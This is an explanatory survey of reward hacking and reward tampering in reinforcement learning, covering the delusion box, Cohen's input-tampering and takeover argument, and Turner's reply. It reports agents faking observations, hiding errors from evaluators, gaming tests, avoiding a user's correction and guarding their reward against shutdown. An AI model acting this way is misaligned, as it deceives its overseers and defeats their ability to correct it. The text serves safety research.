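# Tamper-proof reward mechanisms in AI, and the gap between apparent and real success

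## What a reward signal measures, and the ways it can be corrupted

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial intelligence (AI) system, called an agent, by trial and error. After the agent acts, it receives a reward signal, which is a number that rates how it is doing, and it adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers. The reward signal can mislead in two broad ways. The agent may gain control of the mechanism that produces the signal, or the mechanism may work exactly as designed and still give a high reward when the agent has not done the task.

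A reward signal can mislead even when nothing has tampered with the mechanism that produces it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an attempt to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. People watched short videos and chose which of two attempts looked better, and the hand's controller trained on those choices instead of a written formula for grasping. It learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on a flat screen. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, trace the failure to evaluators who sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, and so approved the wrong behaviour. OpenAI fixed this particular case by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

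The videos were genuine, and the software correctly turned people's answers into rewards. But those answers tracked whether the goal appeared accomplished, so a hovering hand could earn reward without touching the ball. The controller need not have been trying to deceive anyone. Training strengthens whatever movements win comparisons, and hovering won them and was presumably much easier to stumble on than a real grasp.

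### How reinforcement learning works

At each moment the environment is in some state, meaning its full situation. For the robot hand, this is the position and motion of every finger and of the ball. The agent picks an action, such as a command to the motors, using its policy, the rule for choosing an action from the information it has. The environment then returns a reward and moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats. Some tasks end, as games do, but traffic control, one of the examples in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has no natural end. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over the whole run, so an agent may accept a poor reward now to get better ones later.

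The simplest theory assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the world, but a robot with a camera sees only part of it. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, therefore distinguishes the state of the world, the observation that reaches the agent (such as a camera image), and the agent's own internal state, which it updates after every observation and uses to choose its next action. The people who judged the robot hand were like an agent with one camera, because they had to guess the state from what they observed.

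### From the world to the number, and from the number to the policy

The sensors, the function that scores their readings, and any human feedback that updates that function together make up the reward process. In OpenAI's project people sat inside it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the method, variants of which AI companies have since used to tune chat models such as ChatGPT. The agent acts. The system cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from recordings of its behaviour, and a person picks the better clip, typically within three to five seconds. A neural network called the reward predictor then learns to give scores that agree with those choices. If its scores add up to *a* over the first clip and *b* over the second, it puts the chance that the person prefers the first at

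exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)).

Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The software adjusts the predictor to fit these probabilities to people's choices as closely as possible, while the agent trains on the predictor's scores. Whether a hand really held a ball affects the fitting only through what people said about the clips.

A reward process can fail at any of four steps: a sensor measures the world, the sensor's reading goes to a scoring rule, the rule produces a number, and training uses that number to change the policy.

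Sensors show only part of the world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no messes. The robot can earn this reward either by cleaning the office or by shutting off its vision.

A scoring rule can give the wrong score even when its readings are accurate. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The rule rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the block over instead. Rules that a network learns from people have the same weakness. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an experiment on Atari video games in which researchers froze a trained reward predictor and trained a new agent against it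 from scratch. The predicted score rose over time while the real game score collapsed.

The reward number must also be stored in a memory register that some piece of code writes to. In *Super Mario World*, certain sequences of moves let a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so a capable agent could in theory use them to raise its own score. In 2018, Leike and colleagues called the existing examples of this kind "somewhat contrived" and left open whether careful software design would prevent the problem in practice.

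People most easily forget the step in which the reward number shapes the agent's policy. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". On this view, rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens its routines for recognising and seeking trash, but need not make it value the number itself. An agent that could reach its own reward register might therefore have no interest in doing so, which weakens any argument that assumes the agent is bent on maximising reward. But even a perfectly accurate number could leave an agent with the wrong habits.

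In toy worlds, researchers can measure the gap between an agent's reward and its real success, because they know both. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, placed language models in small grid worlds that keep two scores, an observed reward and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In one world the agent should water tomatoes, but it can also step onto a tile that makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model from OpenAI, averaged 13.26 on the observed reward and 3.41 on the hidden score. In another world the observed reward leaves out the penalty for a hazardous shortcut whenever a supervisor is absent, and the same model averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden score. This second gap is weaker evidence of reward hacking than it appears, because all four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there,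 which suggests that they were ignoring the hazard more than exploiting the supervisor's absence.

The prompts also withheld the goal, so some of the failures could be due to ignorance. Çağatan and Zhao tested this by telling one model to complete laps in a boat-racing world. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, but a different model scored 48.42 without the hint, so ignorance explains only part of the shortfall. When Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models directly on the observed reward, the gap widened. The models were competent enough at the start to find a strategy that earned reward, and they settled into it before they found the safer one.

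### Gaming and tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the implemented reward function, which is actually running, from the intended reward function, which the designers want. A flipped Lego block gets a high reward under the implemented function but a low one under the intended function. Reward hacking means getting reward in unintended ways, and it includes both gaming and tampering.

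In reward gaming, an agent exploits a flaw in the implemented reward rule without interfering with the reward process. Suppose a designer notices that a cleaning robot uses more bleach the more it cleans, and so rewards it for the bleach it uses. Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot can earn this reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

Reward-function tampering changes the rule that computes the reward. Designers usually assume that the agent will not edit the rule's code or interfere with the feedback that trains it. Under these conditions, they expect the implemented rule to match the intended one, or come to match it. Everitt and colleagues define reward-function tampering as an agent causing such a condition to fail. The crudest form is wireheading, named after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.

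If the reward function keeps learning from people, an agent can also corrupt it by influencing their feedback, without changing the code. This is called feedback tampering, and it counts as reward-function tampering because it changes the reward function. One of Everitt and colleagues' hypothetical agents receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to design its own update that would always give it the maximum reward. A milder form involves no hacking. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a navigation service could satisfy its users by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach, instead of by giving good directions.

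Reward-input tampering leaves the reward rule intact but feeds it false information. For example, a self-driving car is correctly rewarded for reaching its destination, but it finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and it stops driving. Sensor readings also change for innocent reasons, such as a robot turning its head, so Everitt and colleagues count a change as tampering only if it pushes the relationship between the task-relevant facts and the sensor's readings outside the range the designers intended. A robot that tapes a picture over its camera lens meets this definition because, although the camera still accurately shows what is in front of it, it no longer carries information about the room.

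All of these definitions depend on the designers' assumptions, so an observer cannot always classify a case by watching the agent. The robot hand is one example. Krakovna and colleagues list it as specification gaming, their broad term for satisfying an objective's literal wording, and blame inaccurate human feedback. But a hand that blocks the camera's view also resembles a picture placed over the lens, and using the mistaken verdicts to train the scoring rule resembles feedback tampering. The label matters because Leike and colleagues expect gaming to require a more accurate reward model, and tampering to require stronger protection of the software, hardware and feedback. OpenAI used neither remedy and instead added white lines to improve the evaluators' view.

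### Two questions about a tamper-proof reward

Textbook theory assumes that designers have put the scoring rule out of the agent's reach. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* treats the computation of reward as part of the agent's environment because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. That is reasonable for an agent in a sealed simulator, but for one that acts in the world it is an engineering claim that may be false. Every task specification has a physical form that the agent might be able to alter, whether a file on a computer or preferences in somebody's head. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working indefinitely as agents become more capable, and they look instead for designs that remove the motive to tamper.

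Even if an agent cannot change the reward rule, the signal may not track the goal. The GPS car suggests this, as does the delusion box, a thought experiment in which an agent controls everything its reward mechanism takes as input. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about rewards that come from human judgement when evaluators see only part of what an agent does. In the paper's example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. A user who sees no errors cannot tell whether the installation succeeded or whether it failed and the assistant hid the message. If the user tends to assume it succeeded, training rewards the assistant for hiding errors.

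Every run of the agent has a true total reward and a believed total, which is what an evaluator would expect the reward to be after seeing only the observations. The believed total equals the true total, plus any overestimate, minus any underestimate. Training on the evaluator's feedback favours the policy with the highest believed total. If that policy has a lower true total than the best one available, it must cause more overestimation or less underestimation than the best policy does. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification when the agent gives up true reward to achieve it, for example by cluttering its output with needlessly detailed logs. The proof treats observations as a fixed function of the state. It also assumes that evaluators choose consistently given what they believe, apart from random error, which Lang and colleagues regard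 as an optimistic model of people. The gap between believed and true reward does close for an ideal reasoner who knows the agent's policy exactly, but no actual evaluator is in that position.

One possible way around misleading sensors and misled evaluators is to compute the reward from the agent's world model, the part of the agent that represents its situation and predicts what will happen. A controller with a good world model could predict that the hand's fingers would grasp nothing if they closed now.

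An agent's belief state is its current internal estimate of what the world is like. This may be an explicit list of probabilities, say 90% that the ball is on the table and 10% that it is in the hand, or a pattern of activity inside a neural network. Either way, it can contain only information that the agent's past actions and observations have revealed.

In a neural network, that pattern is a long list of unlabeled numbers, and a scoring rule needs some way to read it. A probe is a small model that estimates something from a network's internal activations, such as whether the network represents a given statement as true. Researchers usually fit the probe on examples with known answers, then rely on it where the answers are unknown.

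## The delusion box: a sealed reward mechanism fed with false inputs

A scoring rule that an agent cannot alter still needs information about the world. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what several kinds of extremely intelligent agent would do if they could rewrite that information before it reached the rule. They called the device for rewriting it a delusion box, and concluded that most of the agents would switch it on and leave it on.

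### Four agents and a box

Ring and Orseau modelled their agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. It gives each program a starting probability, discards those that its observations contradict, and takes the action with the highest expected value across the programs that remain. No real computer could run AIXI, but it is still a useful model because more intelligence will not fix a failure that occurs even in an agent this capable.

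The delusion box sits between the world and the agent's senses. Every action has two parts, an ordinary action in the world and a short program for the box. The world responds with an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the output. A robot that can tape a picture over its own camera has a crude delusion box. The box starts with a program that passes everything through unchanged. The agent isn't told that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to be as confident of this as their arguments require.

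At this stage nothing can alter the agent's code. All four agents plan the same way, but they differ in their utility function, which scores the agent's history so far, and in how much weight they put on later steps.

| Agent | Utility at a given step | Weight on the future |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward, between 0 and 1, contained in the latest observation | Equal weight on each of the next *m* steps |
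| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | Halves with every step of delay |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | Equal weight on each of the next *m* steps |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the total starting probability of all the worlds that still fit its history | Counts only the step that lies *m* steps ahead |

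The reward-seeking agent programs the box to report a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step. Only doubt about whether the box exists could hold it back, and Ring and Orseau work out how much doubt that takes. Let P(DB) be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and let *r* be the average reward per step that it expects from behaving honestly. Trying to use the box earns 1 per step if the box exists and at least 0 if it does not, so the attempt is worth at least P(DB). Honest behaviour earns *r* if the box exists and at most 1 if it does not. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

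P(DB) > P(DB) × *r* + (1 − P(DB)).

Collecting the P(DB) terms on the left gives P(DB) × (2 − *r*) > 1, or

P(DB) > 1 / (2 − *r*).

If honest work earns 0.5 per step, the agent switches to the box once it is about 67% sure the box works. If honest work earns 0.9, it needs to be about 91% sure, because it has less to gain. Making the task easier or raising the honest rewards therefore only delays the switch. As long as honest work earns less than 1, a confident enough agent will switch.

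The derivation is also biased towards honest work, because it assumes that such work would earn a perfect reward in a world without a box. If honest work earned *r* with or without a box, the agent would switch once P(DB) exceeded *r*, which lowers the two thresholds to 50% and 90%. An agent that could try the box for one step and then go back to work would risk even less.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents of this family, gives the agent the same opportunity in a small grid world. One tile lets the agent modify its own sensors so that every later reward reads as the largest whole number JavaScript can safely handle, roughly 10 to the power of 16, which is far more than it could earn by following the rules.

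The goal-seeking agent is a better case than the reward-seeking agent for judging whether a tamper-proof scoring rule is enough. The reward-seeking agent receives its reward from outside, so the box can overwrite that reward directly. The goal-seeking agent's test for success is part of its own unalterable code, which always applies it correctly. But the test takes only observations as input, so the agent can pass it by using the box to fake them. Suppose faking them takes one step and reaching the goal honestly takes five. Utility halves with each step of delay, so if P(DB) is the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, faking success is worth at least P(DB) × 1/2 and honest success at most 1/32. The agent will therefore use the box if P(DB) is greater than 1/16.

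The prediction-seeking agent has the box output something trivially predictable, such as an endless run of zeros. It will do this long before it understands its surroundings, because it takes fewer mistakes to learn that the world contains a delusion box than to learn everything else about it. Once the agent thinks that a box more likely than not exists, it stops looking at the real observations, since they could only cause more errors.

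The knowledge-seeking agent has no use for such a sequence. It gains utility by ruling out possible worlds, and it already knows what program it sent to the box, so the output cannot help it distinguish between possible worlds that contain a box. Only observations from the world can do that. Ring and Orseau argue this for an ideal agent that already knows the true environment, and they claim only that it will not consistently use the box. They expect an agent that has to learn the environment to eventually behave the same way.

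Ring and Orseau label most of their results "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. The reward-seeking case hardly needs more rigour, since its conclusion follows mostly from the inequality. The knowledge-seeking case rests more on intuition, yet they use it to suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent seems a poor choice for anyone who wants a particular job done. It resists the box because it has no preference about how the world turns out, so it would study a dirty office as readily as a clean one.

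The delusion box defeats the other three agents because they all score what they observe. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) argues that an agent should instead score its model of the world.

### When the world can also change the agent's code

So far, the agents have risked nothing by deluding themselves. Ring and Orseau next place the agent's code inside the world, where both the agent and its surroundings can read and rewrite it. They compare the four agents with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its original code is intact and 0 otherwise.

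In the case they analyse, the reward-seeking agent's code is either the original or a "simpleton" that repeats the same action forever and sets the box to output a reward of 0. An optimal agent with its original code programs the box to output 1, so it receives the maximum reward at every step until something replaces it with the simpleton, and 0 afterwards. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when its code is intact, which is also how the survival agent's utility is defined. Both agents look equally far ahead, so the same behaviour is optimal for both. The designers' intended task no longer affects what the reward-seeking agent does.

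This is a special case with only one possible replacement, and the argument covers only the optimal agent. Ring and Orseau think it is reasonable to expect something similar from learning agents in general. Their case also assumes that the box can falsify the reward without changing the rest of the observation. They compare the reward-seeking agent's use of the box to human drug use, except that the agent can still see and reason as well as before, so it can watch for threats while collecting its false reward.

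The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are in a worse position because they must replace what they see to benefit from the box. An agent that blinds itself cannot notice that something is about to rewrite its code. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. If it can reach its goal easily enough and without danger, it might even do so without the box. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, but it learns nothing merely by surviving, so it keeps investigating the world.

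### Can an agent learn what its reward stands for?

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent is defined to value the reward number in its observations. A designer could instead build an agent that starts out unsure what its reward represents, but Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that such an agent cannot learn from experience that the number stands for a clean office or a healthy patient. If people send a large reward whenever the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

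Cohen explains the argument with an imaginary box in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that perfectly measures how good the world is compared with how good it could be. A camera points at the display, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The example removes the difficulty of measuring what people value and leaves only the problem of getting the measurement to the agent.

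In what Cohen calls the distal model, the agent's reward equals the number on the box, while in the proximal model it equals the number the camera reads. So far, the two numbers have always matched, so both models fit everything the agent has seen. To find out which is right, the agent could hold a paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward would then equal the number on the paper, because the software passes on the camera's reading. An agent that runs this experiment will drop the distal model, which its designers wanted, and adopt the proximal one, under which it can get more reward by controlling the camera.

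One of the podcast's hosts suggests staging this trick during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replies that the correction also has to reach the agent through some physical signal, such as a button that marks a reward as false. The agent can then adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which its reward is the number the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Cohen allows that enough such complications might make the proximal model too elaborate for the agent to consider.

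The full argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen sets out in the interview:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so will run a test when the information is worth the cost.
3. It does not begin by treating the distal model as vastly more plausible than the proximal one.
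4. Experiments that would distinguish the two models are cheap.
5. The agent has a wide enough range of actions that some plan would let it take over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead to an agent that tampers with its inputs, and the last two make it dangerous. Several of them can fail. A chess program would probably violate the third, because "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler theory than one involving a planet, a computer and software that decides who has won. A program that used the simple theory would never test the other. Cohen thinks this protection disappears once an agent's job requires it to understand cameras and computers anyway, because representing the proximal model then adds little complexity. The fourth assumption fails for an agent that maximizes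 only its next few rewards, because experiments would use up too much of that short period. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the second assumption, and gives this as a reason to think it could be safe.

The step from tampering to taking over the world needs the most defending. The other host asks why an agent would take over the world when it could quietly edit the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen answers that people would notice and shut the agent down, so the edit would bring high reward for perhaps a day. An agent that adds up rewards over a very long future has to secure the cell against everyone who might interfere. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent became a survival agent for the same reason.

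The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a news summary of the paper, gives the example of an agent that glues a photograph of a smiling person over its camera and then gets rid of anyone who might remove it. Such an agent would keep using energy to guard against ever smaller risks, even a comet strike, until it was competing with people for the resources they need to grow food. This conclusion assumes that the agent will always try to make future reward more likely, however likely it already is.

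Cohen's remedies break one of the assumptions. In one proposal, an agent and a human operator share a sealed room. The agent can act only by displaying text, and it counts only the rewards it receives before the operator leaves. It might well flatter or mislead the operator to get those rewards. But it would gain nothing from events outside the room, and if the engineers had sealed the room well enough, it could not influence those events before the episode ended.

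### Does training produce agents that want reward?

Everything above concerns agents that choose their actions to maximise reward. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* questions whether training produces such agents. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. A system can score very well in training without having that preference.

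In the earlier example, rewards strengthen a robot's routines for picking up trash. Suppose each reward comes from a person pressing a button that plays no part in those routines. By the time the robot is clever enough to work out what the button does, it already has habits and aims that concern trash. It could press the button itself, but it could foresee that this would only train it to press buttons and leave trash on the floor, so it has a reason not to. Turner accepts that the outcome changes if the robot stumbles on the button early in training, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict the effects of pressing it.

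Textbook theorems guarantee that certain algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner responds that these theorems require the agent to explore its options exhaustively, and that a real machine that tried everything would soon destroy itself. The fact that training selects for high reward also doesn't show that an agent will seek reward itself. If a robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches some goal, training selects just as strongly for reaching the goal.

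The essay deals mainly with model-free policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust a policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely, without building a separate model of the environment to plan with. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but denies that real training approaches AIXI as systems become more capable. His position is consistent with Ring and Orseau's analysis of their own agents, so the dispute is over whether anyone will build something similar.

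Cohen thinks that a sufficiently capable agent would have to treat some observation as evidence about what it should be doing. For example, an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another cannot rely on habits alone, because each game rewards different things, so it needs evidence such as the score on the screen. Any such observation arrives through a physical channel, and the agent can interfere with that channel. Cohen also doubts that an agent could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it.

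Part of this disagreement is about words. Turner's side would say a chess program simply wants to win, while Cohen would say it is certain that reward comes from winning, and Cohen grants that these are the same thing. In Cohen's terms, the third assumption fails for Turner's trash robot, because the robot is so strongly biased towards the distal model that it never seriously considers the proximal one. The remaining question is whether training creates a bias that strong and whether it lasts. Turner gives a plausible account of how it could arise, in which useful habits form before the agent understands its reward, but Cohen also plausibly explains why it would be a handicap in work where the goal keeps changing.

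Both sides also appeal to evolution. It selected humans for leaving descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Turner takes this as evidence that selecting for something does not produce agents that pursue it. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and responds only to what has happened. It has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A learning algorithm with a model of the world could generate imaginary cases in which the old habits stop working, and train the agent on those.

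A LessWrong discussion, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, raises a different objection, that a model-free algorithm can train a network that itself plans for reward. One contributor describes two levers, only one of which pays out. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever. If the payout then moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one until many more rounds of training undo the habit, much as Turner would predict. The same algorithm can instead train a recurrent network, which has a memory, by feeding it the history of its rewards while the payout keeps moving. After a few failures, this network switches levers without further training.

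The example shows that model-free training can produce more than fixed habits. It does not show that the network prefers reward to the task, because getting the payout is the whole task. To show that preference, the experiment would have to give the network a way to raise the reported payout without pulling the right lever.

Another contributor to the discussion accepts Turner's point for model-free systems but thinks it is irrelevant to the agents that people should worry about, which would be model-based. Such agents predict the results of possible actions and choose the one with the highest expected sum of future rewards. On this view, a capable planner will pursue reward more strictly than humans do, unless its designers take great care to prevent it.

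Even planners may not aim at the reward itself. *Reward Function Design* points out that in the common actor-critic architecture, an agent judges a plan by consulting a learned value function, which estimates how much reward will follow. Training pushes these estimates towards the true reward, but they can be badly wrong about situations unlike any the agent has met, and a first attempt at tampering would usually be such a situation. The value function might therefore rate the plan poorly even though it would bring in an enormous reward. That protection could be short-lived, since a successful attempt would give training a very large reward to learn from.

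*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats these positions as rival predictions about which motives survive training. A motive spreads if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. A desire for reward can do this, and so can a different long-term goal, if the agent sees that scoring well now will give it influence later. A set of narrow habits can also do it if together they happen to earn full reward. Since all of these can produce the same behaviour during training, the reward alone cannot determine which one develops. That also depends on other factors, such as what the network learned beforehand and which motives are simplest to represent. Narrow habits give an agent no guidance in a new environment, whereas an agent that asks what will earn reward can still work out what to do there.

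*Physics of RL* turns that weakness into a small mathematical model. It divides an agent's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about reward and those in which it relies on local skill. If *p* is the share of attempts of the reward-seeking kind, the expected reward is

*p* × (average reward when reward-seeking) + (1 − *p*) × (average reward from local skill).

Training raises *p*, the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, when those attempts do better than attempts that rely on local skill. It also improves both kinds of attempt, so in a single environment local skill can catch up before reward-seeking becomes common. If skills have to be learned afresh in each environment but reward-seeking carries over, adding environments favours reward-seeking, which becomes dominant past some critical number of environments. That number is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start.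 Much of this follows from the assumption that reward-seeking transfers better than local skill, which nobody has yet measured in a real training run.

In this model, much depends on how often an agent thinks about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner's trash robot never did. Language models, however, have already been trained on a lot of text about reward by then. In 2025 Turner conceded that the original essay had overlooked this and that training might well strengthen such thoughts. *Physics of RL* cites cases in which language models began to reason about reward during training, though no one had set out to make them do so.

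## Rocks and diamonds: removing the agent's motive to tamper

If training might produce agents that seek reward, the most direct precaution is to keep the reward process out of their reach. Engineers could put the scoring code in read-only memory, encrypt it, or run it on separate hardware that sends the agent only a number. Alternatively, they could leave the reward process within reach and design an agent that gains nothing by tampering. Everitt and colleagues prefer this second approach because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most barriers.

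### Isolation and the sealed room

Isolation is harder for real tasks than for video games, because judging whether an agent has done a real task takes a complex mechanism, and the agent may be able to influence part of it. Encrypting the scoring code doesn't protect the camera that feeds it, and a scoring rule that keeps learning from people needs a channel for their feedback, which the agent may also be able to influence. Current systems already give some grounds for concern. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) describes AI agents that exploit the automated tests meant to check their work, sometimes despite instructions not to.

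A defender of isolation could reply that an agent able to alter its tests was never isolated from them. A barrier also has to hold only against the agent behind it, not against every future agent. And it works whatever the agent wants, whereas removing a motive requires knowing what the agent is trying to maximise, which Turner and Cohen disagree about. These are good reasons to have a barrier, but weaker reasons to rely on one as agents improve, because the people testing it may eventually be less capable than the agent they want to contain.

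Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine a barrier with a limit on what the agent tries to achieve. They use the sealed room that Cohen proposes as a remedy, in which only rewards received before the operator leaves count. The walls separate the agent from the outside world, but its reward process is in the room with it, because the operator types in the rewards there. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and the agent receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

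However, the rewards the agent has already earned are numbers in a computer's memory. As with the camera and the numbered box, the agent might suspect that the stored number matters, not the one the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would later change the memory.

Cohen and colleagues respond by making such theories improbable from the start. Like AIXI, their agent weighs many programs that could be producing what it observes. Each program has a fixed number of memory cells, ℓ, for the calculations it does during an episode, and its starting probability includes the factor β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, ten extra cells make a program about a thousand times less probable. Tracking how the agent's actions change the outside world should take extra memory, so the penalty favours programs that model the outside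 world as frozen until the door opens.

They prove that as β approaches 0, which makes the penalty harsher, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with harmless theories approaches 1. The proof assumes that any accurate but dangerous theory needs more memory than the truth. The evidence for this assumption is loose. Among agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment. The guarantee does not cover the agent's early behaviour, and no real computer could run the algorithm.

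Even in a perfect room, the agent might mislead the operator. Cohen and colleagues think people could fix this by trial and error. For example, after finding a flaw in one proposal, they could ask the agent for the best argument against the next. This seems reasonable as long as nobody acts on a harmful proposal outside the room before finding its flaw.

### A grid with its reward rule on the floor

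Everitt and colleagues compare ways of removing the motive to tamper in a small gridworld. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a floor of square tiles, and its reward at each step depends on what is in a goal area:

reward = *d* × (number of diamonds) + *r* × (number of rocks).

The weights *d* and *r* are each either +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, so they intend *d* to be +1 and *r* to be −1, but the agent starts with a rule that rewards rocks instead. Each weight has a tile that flips its sign when the agent steps on it. Stepping on another tile, which represents the user, sets both weights to their intended values. The designers assume that the agent will neither visit the weight tiles nor walk around the user, so doing either counts as tampering.

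Suppose the goal area contains one diamond and one rock. The reward is 0 under both the initial and the intended weights, but 2 if the diamond and rock weights are each +1. The table shows how five kinds of agent behave, assuming each plans perfectly.

| Design | How it scores a possible future | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | By whatever rule will be in force at each step | Sets both weights to +1 and gathers rocks and diamonds |
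| Current rule, planning for later selves | By today's rule, allowing for changes in its own later behaviour | Avoids the user and the weight tiles, and gathers rocks |
| Current rule, ignoring later changes | By today's rule, as if it would always guide its actions | Passes the user and gathers diamonds |
| Direct learning | By what it expects to learn about the intended rule | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |
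| Counterfactual reward function | By the rule the user would have set if the agent had followed a safe policy | Predicts that this rule rewards diamonds, and gathers them |

### How a diagram exposes a motive

Everitt and colleagues analyse these agents with causal influence diagrams, which show what can affect what in a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamond shapes for the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides.

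To find out whether an agent could have a motive to influence something, look for a chain of arrows that starts at one of its decisions, passes through that thing and ends at a reward. The standard agent's diagram contains both of these chains:

- action at step 1 → layout of the grid at step 2 → reward at step 2
- action at step 1 → reward rule at step 2 → reward at step 2

The designers want the agent to earn reward by changing the layout, but it can also earn reward by changing the rule. If a diagram has no chain of arrows through the rule, the agent cannot gain by influencing the rule, however capable the agent is. If there is such a chain, the agent may or may not have a motive to change the rule, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible. For instance, a standard agent would have no reason to change a rule that already gave the maximum reward in every state.

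In some diagrams, every chain from an item to a reward passes through one of the agent's later decisions. In that case, the agent's only possible reason to influence the item is to make it more informative for those decisions.

The method describes the actual world, whereas an agent plans with its beliefs. In the sealed room, the agent's actions cannot affect the current episode's rewards through the outside world, but an agent that believed the memory theory would think they could. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring diagram does not by itself guarantee that the agent will behave well, which is why they also needed the memory penalty.

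### Scoring the future by today's rule

According to Everitt and colleagues, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem of an agent tampering with its reward function. Schmidhuber was designing Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that computes their reward. The proposed solution was for the agent to simulate possible futures and score them all with its current reward function.

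Sₜ is the state of the grid at a future step *t*, and Θₜ is the reward rule in force at that step. A standard agent adds up R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over all future steps. Under Schmidhuber's scheme, an agent choosing its action at step *k* adds up R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead. This change removes the agent's motive to use the weight tiles. Setting the diamond weight to +1 would not raise the score the agent gives to a future full of diamonds, because the agent would still use the current weight of −1. The agent might prefer a more generous current rule, but that rule is already in place by the time it acts.

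Under this scheme, changing the rule also changes the agent's objective, so the agent may undo its own work. It could spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, receive a correction, and then spend several more pushing them out to make room for diamonds. How it handles this depends on whether it takes the change into account when planning.

An agent that plans for its later selves will foresee that passing the user would turn it into a diamond gatherer. Today's rule gives diamonds a negative score, so the agent walks around the user. Avoiding the correction counts as tampering under the designers' definition, even though the agent doesn't edit the rule to inflate its reward. The problem arises because the agent's action affects the future rule, which affects what its future self does, which in turn affects the layout that today's rule scores.

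The other agent plans as if its current rule would guide all of its future actions, an idea Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had used to design agents that people could safely interrupt. It therefore sees no benefit in avoiding the user, whose tile is directly below its starting position. Because there is a wall to its right, avoiding that tile would take a detour, so the agent walks over it, receives the correction, and scores futures by the corrected rule from then on.

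The agent's success therefore depends partly on the layout, because it neither seeks correction nor resists it. If the user were in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep gathering rocks. If a weight tile lay on its shortest route, the agent would step on it with the same indifference.

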